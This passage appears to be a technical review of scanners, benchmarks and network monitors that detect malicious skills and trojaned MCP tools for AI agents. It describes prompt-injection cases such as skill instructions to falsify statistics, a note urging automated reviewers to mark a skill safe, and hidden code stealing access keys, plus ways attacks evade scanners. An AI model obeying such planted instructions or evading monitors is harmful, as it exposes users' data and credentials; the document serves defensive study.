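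The guarantee also doesn't cover what a model does after reading natural-language instructions, because the four levels describe only access to resources. If a skill's instructions lead the agent to open a password file, the agent does so with its own permissions. One of the skills VirusTotal found, which looked up World Health Organization statistics, included an instruction to always report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero. Following that instruction requires no more access than the same skill would need without it.

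On Bhardwaj's test set of 270 malicious and 270 benign skills, SkillFortify raised no false alarms, and the reported scores imply that it missed about 20 of the malicious ones. Bhardwaj also reports that following the flow of information (data-flow analysis) caught no skill that text patterns had missed, although a sentence in the paper's introduction claims the opposite. This result is evidence against using data-flow analysis for attacks like those in the test set. It is weaker evidence against using it for new attacks, such as the forecast skill, for which nobody has yet written a pattern.

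### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives some or all of a tool's text and code, along with instructions on what to look for, and returns a verdict or a list of findings. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent scanner that uses fixed rules for known flaws in AI software but an LLM judge for MCP servers and skills. The scanner's designers write the judge's detection criteria in ordinary language because they think many flaws in servers and skills can't be expressed as fixed patterns.

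VirusTotal's version, Code Insight, uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The model reads a skill's main instruction file, then any scripts and other files it refers to, and summarises what the skill does from a security perspective. In the "Yahoo Finance" skill, it identified the compulsory download as a way of delivering malware. By early February 2026, it had analysed 314 skills from the same publisher and classified all of them as malicious.

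A judge that is given the whole forecast skill could detect that weather forecasts don't require the user's access keys. It could still wrongly pass the skill if the documentation offered a plausible reason, such as a need to include the settings in error reports. Unlike the code analyses, a judge can also evaluate the version whose instructions tell the agent to send the file.

Models are less reliable at following data through complicated code. Cisco says they can miss subtle paths and report connections that don't exist. One of its scanners therefore first uses data-flow analysis to trace the tool's inputs across functions and files. A model then compares the results with the tool's documentation to look for undisclosed behaviour. Cisco says this would have caught a real email tool that secretly copied messages to an outsider, although this is a judgement made in hindsight, not a test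 result.

Other misses happen because the judge never receives the relevant text. In 56 malicious skills, VirusTotal found the harmful instruction far below the point where the file appeared to end, and it warns that scanners may cut the instruction off if they truncate long files. Text in a skill can also mislead the judge. One skill contained a note telling automated reviewers that it had passed an audit and that they should mark it as safe, though VirusTotal still classified it as malicious. To guard against such manipulation, Tencent's scanner treats everything it reads as untrusted, and NVIDIA includes protections in SkillSpector's prompt.

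A judge's false alarms often involve tools that are carelessly written but not malicious. VirusTotal says that many of the skills Code Insight flagged as dangerous merely had poor security, such as access keys written into the code or excessive permissions. Those warnings are useful to a developer, but they are false positives when the goal is to detect attacks.

Running the model several times can reduce chance errors. Cisco's skill scanner has a mode that does this and keeps only the findings that appear in most runs. If each run independently flags a given problem with probability p, at least two of three runs will flag it with probability 3p² − 2p³. A false alarm that occurs in 10% of runs is then kept about 3% of the time. A real attack flagged in 80% of runs is kept about 90% of the time, but one flagged in only 30% is kept about 22% of the time, so majority voting makes subtle attacks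 harder to catch. In practice the benefit is smaller, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same text.

Cisco offers a second filter, a model that reviews the findings from all the other methods and removes likely false alarms. This reduces the work for human reviewers, but the report will also omit any real attack that the model mistakes for a false alarm.

### How SkillGate limits the cost of model calls

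Skill files can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Having a model judge every file is slow and expensive. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by using text patterns to decide which files, and which parts of them, the model needs to read.

SkillGate runs on the developer's computer, between the agent and the sources of its skills. It first checks a new skill against 530 patterns, 428 derived from ATT&CK and 102 from a community collection. If nothing matches, SkillGate accepts the skill without calling a model. In a test on 1,650 skill files, it accepted 1,110 (67%) this way.

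If there is a match, SkillGate extracts the matching text with 500 characters on either side. It sends up to 20 of these extracts to the judge, with a short introduction naming the skill and the file. The extracts can total at most 8,000 characters, so only seven or eight separate ones fit at full length. By default, the judge is a small model, GPT-5.4 mini. It labels the skill safe, suspicious or malicious and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. SkillGate blocks a skill labelled malicious with a confidence of at least 0.7. It quarantines a skill labelled suspicious if the confidence is at least 0.5, and otherwise only warns the user.

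This used 77% fewer input tokens than sending every file in full. Checks took an average of 0.14 seconds when no pattern matched, 2.2 seconds when the model was involved, and 0.8 seconds overall. Another scanner, which gave its judge the full files, took 6.3 seconds.

Only the judge, which is a model, can label a skill malicious, but SkillGate treats a skill that matches none of the patterns as safe without sending it to the judge. It can therefore miss an attack that would be obvious to a model. SkillGate could miss the forecast skill this way if neither its settings file nor its network request were on the list of patterns. Users can tell SkillGate to send every file to the model, but they then lose most of the savings.

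Yang and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know SkillGate is in use and haven't studied its rules. That is true of many attackers now, but it may not be true of later ones because the rules are public. The judge's most common false alarm was documentation containing base64, a standard way of writing data as plain text. Attackers use base64 to conceal commands, but it also appears in honest authors' ordinary examples.

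### Descriptions alone, or code as well

A scanner can apply these methods only to the material it receives. Products that check MCP servers differ greatly in what they receive, even when their names are almost the same.

Cisco's *MCP Scanner* uses both approaches. Most of its modes scan the tool descriptions, general instructions, ready-made prompts, and documents or data that a server provides to the agent. A separate mode scans the server's source code. Cisco calls this "behavioural" scanning, but it examines the code without running it, so it is content scanning as defined here.

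Snyk's *Agent Scan* finds the agents, MCP servers and skills on a computer. It retrieves the servers' tool descriptions and examines the skills' content. The README for version 0.6, reproduced in TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*, lists what the scanner sends to Snyk for analysis, including server configurations, tool names, descriptions and skill content. The list doesn't include the servers' source code.

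If the forecast skill were an MCP server with the same script, a scanner that read only the server's description would miss the leak, however good the scanner's patterns or model.

| Scanner | What it reads | Limits stated by its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco MCP Scanner, most modes | Descriptions, instructions, prompts and data from the server | Source code requires a separate mode |
| Cisco MCP Scanner, source-code mode | The server's code and documentation | Works only if the source code is available |
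| Cisco Skill Scanner | All files for patterns; Python and shell commands for data flow; instructions and scripts for the LLM judge | May miss new techniques; human review remains essential |
| Snyk Agent Scan | MCP tool descriptions and configurations; skill content | Does not yet cover every place where agents keep tools |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | Text, code, dependencies and declared permissions | May miss patterns in languages other than English; cannot read text in images or compiled or encrypted code; does not run the skill |
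| VirusTotal Code Insight | The whole skill, including scripts it refers to | None listed at launch |

Cisco is the most explicit about what a clean result means, stating in its documentation that a scan with no findings "does not guarantee that a skill is secure". Its software reports "is_safe" when the scanner finds no problem of high or critical severity, so a skill with several medium findings would still count as safe.

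Reading a local MCP server's tool descriptions can be risky, because the server has to be running to supply them. Agent Scan starts the server with the command in the user's settings, so a trojaned server could do harm before the scanner has analysed anything. Snyk asks for the user's consent before starting each server and recommends scanning unfamiliar ones in an isolated environment. Cisco's scanner can avoid the problem by reading a saved copy of the descriptions, but someone has to obtain that copy first.

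Source code may also differ from the program that users install. The malicious version of litellm was not in the project's public repository, so a scan of that repository would have missed it. A scanner has to read the package that the launcher will download, along with its dependencies. When a server runs on its operator's machines, users usually cannot confirm which code is running.

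## How accurate are content scanners?

The most accurate content scanners use an LLM judge. In the test that covers the most products, three scanners with a judge caught 87% to 98% of malicious skills but wrongly flagged 16% to 37% of benign ones. Most scanners without a judge raised fewer false alarms but missed more than half of the attacks. These figures depend heavily on which malicious and benign tools the researchers chose.

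### MalSkillBench

Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 are real attacks that 50 accounts published on ClawHub, and 27 come from test files that developers supply with their scanners. A language model wrote the other 3,214. These generated skills include kinds of attack not found among the real ones, and cover 108 combinations of attack type, harmful behaviour and placement within the skill.

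Each generated skill had to work before it entered the collection. A coding agent used it in an isolated container for up to six minutes while the researchers recorded file access, processes and network connections. The skill qualified if the evidence contained a predicted sign of the attack, or if an LLM judge was at least 70% confident that the intended behaviour had occurred. Two reviewers examined 300 of these skills and agreed with every label. Text-only attacks also qualified if the agent noticed the malicious instruction and refused to follow it. Those skills are still malicious, but they may be easier than average for a scanner's judge to recognise.

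The benign skills are the 4,000 most downloaded on ClawHub. Guo and colleagues ran 12 scanner configurations on the whole collection, and the table lists nine of them. The false positive rates and balanced accuracies are calculated from the published counts.

| Scanner | Recall | False alarms | False positive rate | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode with LLM judge | 98.4% | 937 | 23.4% | 80.5% | 0.87 |
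| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard, with LLM judge | 86.6% | 620 | 15.5% | 84.6% | 0.86 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with LLM judge | 92.7% | 1,465 | 36.6% | 71.4% | 0.78 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 384 | 9.6% | 78.5% | 0.63 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 | 2.1% | 93.2% | 0.63 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 | 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.61 |
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | 2,542 | 63.6% | 56.6% | 0.60 |
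| Sentry, fixed rules only | 28.7% | 548 | 13.7% | 67.3% | 0.57 |
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 858 | 21.5% | 28.5% | 0.44 |

With its judge turned on, Cisco's scanner caught 2,254 more malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1,081 more benign ones. Sentry's scanner, with its judge on, caught 2,750 more malicious skills and wrongly flagged 389 more benign ones. Both results look good because half of the skills in this test are malicious. Where malicious skills are rare, the extra false alarms would greatly outnumber the extra catches.

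The judges raise false alarms because popular skills also install helper programs, run commands and ask for access keys, all of which can look like an attack. VirusTotal's antivirus engines avoid this problem because they react only to explicit signs of malware. They flagged 4 benign skills but missed 3,093 malicious ones. Skill Security Scan did worse than guessing, since it flagged a larger share of the benign skills than of the malicious ones.

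Guo and colleagues also tried 11 older tools built for other purposes, either to find malicious software packages or to detect hostile instructions to a model. None was usable alone. Microsoft's OSSGadget caught 97.3% of the malicious skills but flagged 3,587 of the 4,000 benign ones, and Attention Tracker flagged every skill. Datadog's GuardDog raised 49 false alarms but caught only 15.4% of the attacks. Adding one tool of each type to Sentry's scanner didn't help much either. Counting a skill as malicious only when all three tools flagged it brought the false positive rate below 2%, but recall fell to about 36%.

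### Code, text and mixed attacks

The table compares the scanners' recall on the generated skills for attacks in code, in text and in both.

| Scanner | Code (1,346 skills) | Text (1,300 skills) | Mixed (568 skills) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Cisco, with LLM judge | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |

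Text attacks were the hardest for all four configurations. Sentry still scored 97.6% on them, so the paper's abstract is wrong to say that the strongest scanner "collapses" on them. That description fits Cisco's fixed rules and, to a lesser degree, the other two scanners with judges.

Mixed attacks were easy to catch, even though neither half has to look fully malicious. Cisco's fixed rules caught a larger share of them than of pure code attacks. Mixed attacks are probably easy to catch because they still need a script and usually a download, and scanners have rules for both. But all the mixed attacks in this collection follow one of three patterns, so one built differently could be harder to find.

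Among text attacks, scanners had the most trouble with content manipulation, where a skill makes the agent give biased or false answers. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of these skills, and Cisco's scanner with its judge caught 32.1%. Legitimate skills also contain instructions about what role the agent should play and how it should answer, so a judge must decide whether these instructions serve the advertised task. Sentry's full mode caught more than 91% of malicious skills for every behaviour, so small models can make this judgement much of the time, at least when the rest of the scanner supports them.

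### Why real samples alone mislead

Malicious skills from real attacks are too similar to one another to be the only test of a scanner. Of the 703 that Guo and colleagues collected, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite, the method of the ClawHavoc campaign, and two accounts had uploaded 569 (81%). A test on these skills mostly measures whether a scanner recognises that method.

The ranking changes completely when only the real samples count:

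| Scanner | Recall on all 3,944 malicious skills | Recall on the 703 real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with LLM judge | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% |

VirusTotal moves from near the bottom to second place among these four. Nearly all of its success comes from detecting skills that deliver malware. It caught 99.3% of the 609 real skills that did this, but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials, 3 of the 18 that sent files away and 1 of the 15 that tried to gain extra privileges. Outside the real samples, it caught about 7% of the collection.

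Timing probably helped VirusTotal too. To find the real samples, Guo and colleagues started with public reports of malicious skills and then searched for others by the same accounts. Antivirus companies read the same reports and may have added the malware to their lists before the test. For users who installed these skills on the day they appeared, the detection rate may have been lower than 87.9%.

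AI-Infra-Guard has the opposite weakness. It missed about a quarter of the real malware-delivery skills. Many of these consist of a short description and the name of an impersonated package, which Guo and colleagues suggest gives the model little to analyse. A scanner that combined a judge with a list of known malware would address both weaknesses, at least for attacks like these.

### MalTool's trojaned MCP servers

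Hu and colleagues tested scanners on MCP tools. They trojaned 5,727 real Python tools by adding one harmful function to each. The harmful code runs every time the agent calls the tool and performs one of 13 behaviours, with about 440 tools for each. When the researchers ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, all of them carried out the attack and still did their advertised job.

The benign side of the test used 1,147 code repositories containing another 4,846 real tools. The test covered six detectors: VirusTotal, three scanners made for agent tools (AI-Infra-Guard, Cisco's MCP Scanner and Ant Group's MCPScan), and two general code checkers, Bandit and Semgrep. A seventh, combined scanner flagged a tool if any of the six did.

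The table gives recall for some of the 13 behaviours, but the averages cover all of them. The last row gives the share of benign repositories that each scanner flagged. The averages and these shares come from adding up the published results.

| What the hidden code does | Cisco MCP Scanner | AI-Infra-Guard | Bandit | All six combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the tool's inputs to an outside address | 86.4% | 53.1% | 83.2% | 90.7% |
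| Sends local files to an outside address | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.3% | 92.5% |
| Downloads a program | 80.2% | 55.2% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
| Misuses the user's access keys | 47.8% | 47.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Finds and reads the file of access keys | 10.0% | 33.1% | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| Encrypts the agent's files | 5.5% | 26.8% | 68.6% | 99.5% |
| Delays the tool's response | 5.0% | 37.0% | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| Adds false records to a database | 0.0% | 23.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
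| Takes over the graphics processor | 0.0% | 18.2% | 70.0% | 78.5% |
| Average of all 13 behaviours | 37.0% | 36.9% | 86.5% | 92.4% |
| Benign repositories flagged | 0.6% | 37.7% | 62.8% | 65.6% |

The combined scanner's results look strong except in the last row, where it flagged 753 of the 1,147 benign repositories, including about three quarters of those for software development and databases. Hu and colleagues give its accuracy as 81%, but 86% of the items in their test are malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored higher. The combined scanner's balanced accuracy on trojaned tools and benign repositories is about 0.63.

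Bandit causes most of those false alarms. It is designed to find insecure code, which is common in benign tools, so its high recall comes partly from flagging most programs. AI-Infra-Guard flagged 37% of the trojaned tools and 38% of the benign repositories, which is no better than guessing. Ant Group's scanner was about the same, at 37% and 36%. VirusTotal had no false alarms but caught only 4 of the 1,300 trojaned tools submitted to it.

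Two of the researchers inspected 200 tools that were labelled benign but flagged by the combined scanner, to check that they were false alarms. They found nothing explicitly malicious. If those 200 are typical, very few of the apparent false alarms were attacks that the researchers had mislabelled as benign.

Cisco's MCP Scanner was the only one that separated the two groups well for some behaviours. It caught at least 80% of the tools that sent data away or downloaded a program, with just 7 false alarms. It missed most of the attacks that stay on the user's machine, although it caught nearly all the tools that copied their inputs to a local file. The theft of access keys also stays on the machine in this test. The hidden code only finds and reads the file that holds the keys, so a scanner that looks for a path from a secret to the network can't find a complete one.

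Hu and colleagues also ran the scanners on 1,300 tools that contained only harmful code, with no legitimate function. Several attacks were harder to catch in this form. Cisco's scanner caught 1 of 100 harmful-only tools that copied their inputs to a local file, but 90.5% of trojaned tools that did the same. The researchers suggest two explanations for such differences. Scanners with many false alarms will flag some trojaned tools because of their legitimate code, and harmful code may also stand out more when it is unrelated to the rest of the tool. Cisco's low false positive rate rules out the first explanation for its result. The second fits, because saving a user's inputs to a file is suspicious mainly in a tool that is supposed to do something else.

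AI-Infra-Guard's results on MalTool are the hardest to reconcile with those on MalSkillBench, where it had one of the best balances between recall and false alarms. The two tests used different kinds of tool, and several of MalTool's behaviours, such as delaying a response or occupying a processor, are rare in malicious skills, which may explain some of the gap. But AI-Infra-Guard also caught only about half of the trojaned tools that exfiltrated files, a common attack in both settings. Buyers should therefore not assume that a scanner's results on skills apply to MCP servers.

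### Malicious SkillBench

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged 13 public collections of skills, including MalSkillBench, in *Malicious SkillBench*. After removing duplicates, they had 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 benign ones. They also removed 34 skills that one collection had labelled malicious and another benign.

| Scanner | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SkillFortify | 56.6% | 45.1% |
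| Cisco Skill Scanner, without LLM judge | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, without LLM judge | 3.3% | 0.2% |

These figures are much worse than those from MalSkillBench, but the two sets are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues turned off all LLM judges and gave each scanner only the skill's main instruction file, so no scanner could find harmful code in the skill's scripts. They also counted a Cisco finding only if its severity was high or critical. Including medium findings doubled recall to 12.7%, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. They ran Cisco's scanner with an older version of one component than it requires. The results therefore show how the scanners' fixed rules performed on part of a skill, not how the products perform in normal use.

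The comparison within the benchmark is still informative, especially for SkillFortify, whose results show that a scanner's performance on its developer's own examples can be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. SkillFortify's author reported no false alarms on his own test set, part of which is in Malicious SkillBench. On that part, the published figures imply that SkillFortify caught about 87 of 90 malicious skills and flagged none of the 90 benign ones. On two other collections, it caught 16.7% of the malicious skills and flagged 59.8% of the benign ones.

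Wang and colleagues found the same problem with simple classifiers they trained to recognise words typical of malicious skills. On skills from the same collections as its training data, the best classifier caught 96.5% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the benign ones. On three collections not used in training, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but its false positive rate rose to 62.4%. It had apparently learned what benign skills look like in particular collections, and flagged unfamiliar ones as malicious.

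### Weak points in the benchmarks

Generated samples let researchers test attacks that are rare in the wild, but they can contain accidental clues. Wang and colleagues found that removing duplicates reduces MalSkillBench's 3,944 malicious skills to 3,430, and that 904 of its skills contain text left over from the generation process, such as markers around the original skill's instructions. A scanner could flag a skill because of that text rather than the attack. When Wang and colleagues removed such text from their whole benchmark, their own classifiers' scores fell only slightly, so those classifiers weren't relying mainly on it. Nobody has repeated the check for Sentry's scanner or the other LLM judges, so their recall on generated skills could be somewhat too high.

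MalTool has a related problem, because some of the functions it counts as attacks do ordinary things, such as adding a record to a database. A scanner has little reason to flag such a function when it stands alone, so a miss reflects a flaw in the test more than in the scanner. The trojaned versions are a fairer test because the function has no connection to the tool's stated purpose. However, one of the trojaned results is suspicious. Semgrep caught 99.5% of the trojaned tools that encrypted files but only 1 of the 100 stand-alone ones, so it may have reacted to something in the surrounding code or the insertion rather than to the encryption. Neither benchmark focuses on attackers who study a scanner and adapt to it, so recall against deliberate disguise could be lower.

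The choice of benign skills matters just as much, because every false positive rate depends on it. Guo and colleagues chose the most downloaded skills because errors there would affect the most users. But popular skills may not resemble the thousands of obscure ones that a marketplace must also screen, and Wang and colleagues' classifier results suggest that false alarms can rise sharply on unfamiliar material. Guo and colleagues also relied on ClawHub's own screening as evidence that the skills were safe. Wang and colleagues considered this evidence too weak and left all 4,000 skills out of their benign set.

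VirusTotal's 4 false alarms in 4,000 may be too favourable, because its findings are one of the inputs to ClawHub's verdict on a skill (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *ClawHub Security Signals*). Skills that VirusTotal flags are therefore less likely to pass ClawHub's screening and end up in the benign set. The true false alarm rate is probably still very low, because VirusTotal also flagged none of MalTool's 1,147 benign repositories, which came from other sources.

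Products are harder to compare when their judges use different models. In MalSkillBench, AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner both used GPT-5.4 mini, while Sentry's used Claude Haiku 4.5. The test can't show whether Sentry's lead comes from its model, its instructions to the model, or its fixed rules. The model doesn't explain all the differences between scanners, because Cisco's scanner raised more than twice as many false alarms as AI-Infra-Guard with the same model. All three used small, inexpensive models, so the results don't show how well a scanner with a stronger judge would do.

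GPT-5.4 mini also helped select which generated skills entered MalSkillBench. This could have favoured the two scanners that use the same model, since most of the text attacks in the collection are ones whose effects it had detected. But both scanners caught fewer text attacks than Sentry's scanner, so any such advantage was small compared with other differences.

### Scanners on a live marketplace

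Scanners often disagree about ordinary skills on ClawHub. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared VirusTotal, a set of fixed rules and SkillSpector on 67,453 skills. All three flagged only 468 skills (0.69%), and of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by just one. The scanners disagree partly because VirusTotal looks for known malware, while SkillSpector also warns about skills that are risky but not malicious.

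This comparison cannot show which scanner was right. ClawHub judged 206 of the skills malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 (72.8%) and SkillSpector 14. But ClawHub's verdicts came from a language model that was given the scanners' findings, so the 72.8% is not an independent measure of VirusTotal's recall.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, used human reviewers instead. They sampled 180 of the 276 ClawHub skills whose files they could match exactly to the versions the scanners had examined. Two reviewers with software security experience labelled each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 deserved a warning. After adjustment for how the sample was drawn, the marketplace's three scanners caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of such skills.

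That range is well below the recall of the best scanners in MalSkillBench, but it covers more than malware. The reviewers flagged a skill for any definite concern that called for human review, including risks to privacy or money, so a scanner could miss many flagged skills without missing any malware. The 276 skills are also a small and unusual group, because each had to stay on the same version from March to June 2026.

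## How are malicious tools caught while an agent is using them?

Behavioural monitors that run alongside an agent examine network traffic, system calls, and the agent's own record of its tool calls.

As the Flow Nexus example showed, each kind of data captures a different part of an attack. When the trojaned weather tool steals a password file, system calls show the tool opening the file, decrypted traffic shows the passwords being sent out, and the agent's record shows only a correct forecast. The agent's record is more useful against tool poisoning, because the model itself looks up the passwords and passes them on.

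### ShieldNet, step by step

ShieldNet, the detector that Yuan and colleagues built to catch trojaned tools, relies on network traffic. It runs on the same machine as the agent and processes each tool call in four steps:

1. **Capture.** ShieldNet records every packet on the machine's network connection and routes web traffic through a local proxy, a program that relays messages. It blocks QUIC, a newer web protocol that some programs would otherwise use to bypass the proxy.
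2. **Decryption.** Encryption normally prevents anyone between a program and a website from reading their messages. The proxy gets around this by posing as the website, using a certificate that the machine's owner has told it to trust. It reads each message, encrypts it again and sends it on.
3. **Conversion to events.** ShieldNet turns the packets into a list of events in time order, such as looking up a domain name or opening a connection. Each event has a time, a type, a sender, a receiver and a short summary. The decrypted web requests and replies go into the list as additional events. ShieldNet removes unrelated traffic, such as software updates.
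4. **Classification.** A language model reads the list as text, one event per line, and answers with either "benign" or the name of an attack. This model is a version of Qwen3 with only 0.6 billion parameters, which Yuan and colleagues trained on labelled traffic from 30 MCP servers.

During a session, ShieldNet applies the same model to the latest 100 events each time 50 new events arrive. It raises an alert as soon as the model classifies any of these 100-event windows as malicious.

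Yuan and colleagues illustrate the method with a trojaned clock tool. A user asked for the local time in Kolkata to schedule a call. The tool returned the correct time, but first its hidden code sent dozens of requests to a device on the internal network using SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, and copied the device's configuration. About 16 seconds passed between the user's question and the tool's answer.

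GPT-4.1 received the same list of events and classified it as benign because the user had asked for the time and the tool had provided it. ShieldNet identified the attack correctly. A request for the time does not explain a long exchange with network equipment, and the small model had learned in training what traffic a normal tool call produces.

ShieldNet has some access to the tool's inputs and outputs, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as working without them. The agent communicates with its model over the network and the proxy decrypts those messages too, so the event list for the clock tool includes both the user's question and the tool's answer.

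### Results on MCPTrojanBench

The test used 109 servers that were not used in training. It included 992 benign tools and 18,945 trojaned versions of the servers' tools, each containing one of the 29 attacks chosen for their visibility in traffic. To confirm that each attack ran, the researchers first added a harmless signal to its script. They removed the signal before recording the test traffic, so no detector could learn to recognise it. They also picked the attackers' addresses at random from a range that benign tools contact too.

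The table shows results per tool, and a tool counts as flagged if any of its runs is flagged. Recall is calculated from the published balanced accuracy and false positive rate.

| Detector | Evidence | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan | Tool descriptions | 1% | 4.5% | 0.485 | 0.028 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Tool descriptions | 1% | 0.9% | 0.502 | 0.026 |
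| GPT-5.2 as judge | Agent's record | 1% | 1.2% | 0.501 | 0.026 |
| Suricata | Traffic | 3% | 0% | 0.516 | 0.062 |
| Safe-NID | Traffic | 100% | 100% | 0.500 | 0.974 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | Traffic | 83% | 94.2% | 0.445 | 0.884 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Traffic | 81% | 28.4% | 0.762 | 0.886 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Traffic | 82% | 26.5% | 0.780 | 0.897 |
| ShieldNet | Traffic | over 99% | 2.2% | 0.987 | 0.998 |

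The scanners and the judge scored about 0.5 because trojaned tools, by definition, have the same descriptions and outputs as the originals. Suricata, a standard network security program that looks for the signatures of known attacks, recognised very few of the trojaned tools' attacks.

The last column shows why F1, a popular measure, is misleading here. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and ignores the benign tools that a detector correctly passes. About 95% of the tools in this test are malicious, so a detector that flags every tool has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.95, and an F1 of 2 × 0.95 × 1 / (0.95 + 1), or about 0.974. Safe-NID flagged every tool, so it cannot tell a malicious tool from a benign one, but its F1 is higher than those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

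Precision falls in ordinary use because most tools are benign. If 1% of tools were malicious, about 31% of ShieldNet's alarms would be correct, compared with less than 3% of GPT-6 Astra's. Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of the skills in two registries as malicious. At that rate, about 7% of ShieldNet's alarms would be correct.

The large models' false alarms came from mistaking routine network traffic for an attack. Each model labelled between 23% and 28% of benign tools as searching the local network for other machines. Containers on a shared network routinely send requests to find which machine holds a given address, and these look like a search to a model unfamiliar with such traffic. The large models were good at recognising attacks with obvious patterns, such as bursts of lookups for random domain names, but they rarely identified data theft over encrypted connections, which resembles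 the agent's own connections to its model.

These results compare a small model trained on this kind of traffic with large models that were not. Without that training, the small model did worse than guessing, so its advantage came from that training. A large model with the same training might do as well as ShieldNet or better, but it would cost more to run.

Most of ShieldNet's 22 false alarms involved tools that exchange data with outside services, such as advertising platforms, social media and market-data feeds. Yuan and colleagues suggest giving the monitor a list of the services each server is expected to contact. That would probably help, but someone would have to write the lists and keep them up to date.

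False alarms also accumulate with use. ShieldNet wrongly flagged 0.8% of benign runs but 2.2% of benign tools, because each tool ran more than once. If errors were independent, a benign tool would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 calls. But the errors cluster, so a few benign tools would probably cause repeated alarms while most would cause none.

### Attacks and servers not used in training

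Yuan and colleagues left three of the 29 attacks out of the training data to test whether ShieldNet could detect unfamiliar ones. Its F1 on those three was between 0.949 and 0.982. F1 is more informative in this part of the test because a detector that flagged everything would have scored only about 0.55.

However, the three attacks closely resemble attacks in the training data. ShieldNet usually labelled Standard Encoding, in which an attacker disguises commands in a common data format, as Non-Standard Encoding. It labelled Traffic Signaling as Port Knocking, which is a sub-technique of Traffic Signaling. The results therefore show that ShieldNet can recognise variations on attacks it has learned, but they are weaker evidence that it can recognise wholly new ones.

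The results for unfamiliar servers are more convincing. On 17 server categories absent from training, including search and translation, F1 was 0.998 and the false positive rate was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% on familiar categories.

### How quickly an alert arrives

A smaller window gives an earlier alert but more false alarms, because the model has less context and makes more decisions. Yuan and colleagues measured this trade-off on 2,603 benign and 2,900 malicious recordings.

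| Events in the window | New events between checks | Recall | False positive rate | Average delay after the attack ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 99.4% | 2.9% | 5.8 seconds |
| 50 | 25 | 99.6% | 10.1% | 2.7 seconds |
| 30 | 15 | 99.7% | 16.5% | 0.4 seconds |

ShieldNet detects attacks but does not block them, and even with the smallest window, the average alert comes after the attack has finished. By then, a stolen access key would already be on the attacker's server. The user could still cancel the key and remove the tool before the next call.

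ShieldNet took an average of 0.98 seconds to classify one recording on a single graphics card. GPT-5.2 took 3.1 seconds and read about 14,200 tokens per recording, which its provider would charge for. ShieldNet made a normal interaction take 21% longer, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Opus 5. Judges of the agent's record added only about 11%, but they caught almost none of these attacks.

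### The cost of decryption

ShieldNet depends heavily on decryption. When Yuan and colleagues removed the decrypted messages, the false positive rate rose from 2.3% to 89.7% and balanced accuracy fell from 0.987 to 0.551, because ShieldNet could no longer distinguish the agent's legitimate connections to its model and tools from encrypted theft. F1 barely changed, from 0.998 to 0.977, so F1 alone is a poor measure of how much decryption matters here.

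The proxy reduces the user's privacy because it can read their conversations with the model, the documents that tools send and receive, and the keys that programs use to log in to web services. ShieldNet analyses this material on the user's own machine, whereas a monitor built on a commercial model would send it to another company. The proxy is also a security risk, since anyone who stole its private key could impersonate websites to the user's machine.

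### Attacks outside the benchmark

The results on MCPTrojanBench apply only to attacks whose malicious code runs each time the agent calls the tool. The benchmark leaves out delayed attacks, local harm and remote MCP servers. ShieldNet could not detect local harm even if the benchmark included it, because such harm creates no traffic. It also could not tell whether a remote server's operator copies a document that a user has sent there for a legitimate purpose. An attacker could also send out data so slowly that no window contains much of it.

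The same coding agent also wrote the attack scripts for both the training data and the test. The servers differed, but the scripts may share patterns that make them easier to recognise. Until someone tests ShieldNet on malware by other authors, its recall of over 99% is best treated as an optimistic estimate.

A monitor on an ordinary computer also has to identify which traffic belongs to which tool. Yuan and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they recorded traffic from agents in containers, but a developer's laptop may be running a browser, a chat program and several other agents at the same time.

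### System calls

System calls can reveal local harm that produces no network traffic. Existing security products monitor these calls, but those designed for ordinary servers do badly with agents. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, applied the default rules of Falco, a widely used open-source monitor, to 4,047 recorded agent sessions. At least one rule fired in every session, with or without an attack. Falco's rules flag starting a command shell, reading certain account files and writing hidden temporary files. Claude Code, the agent in these sessions, does all three in normal work.

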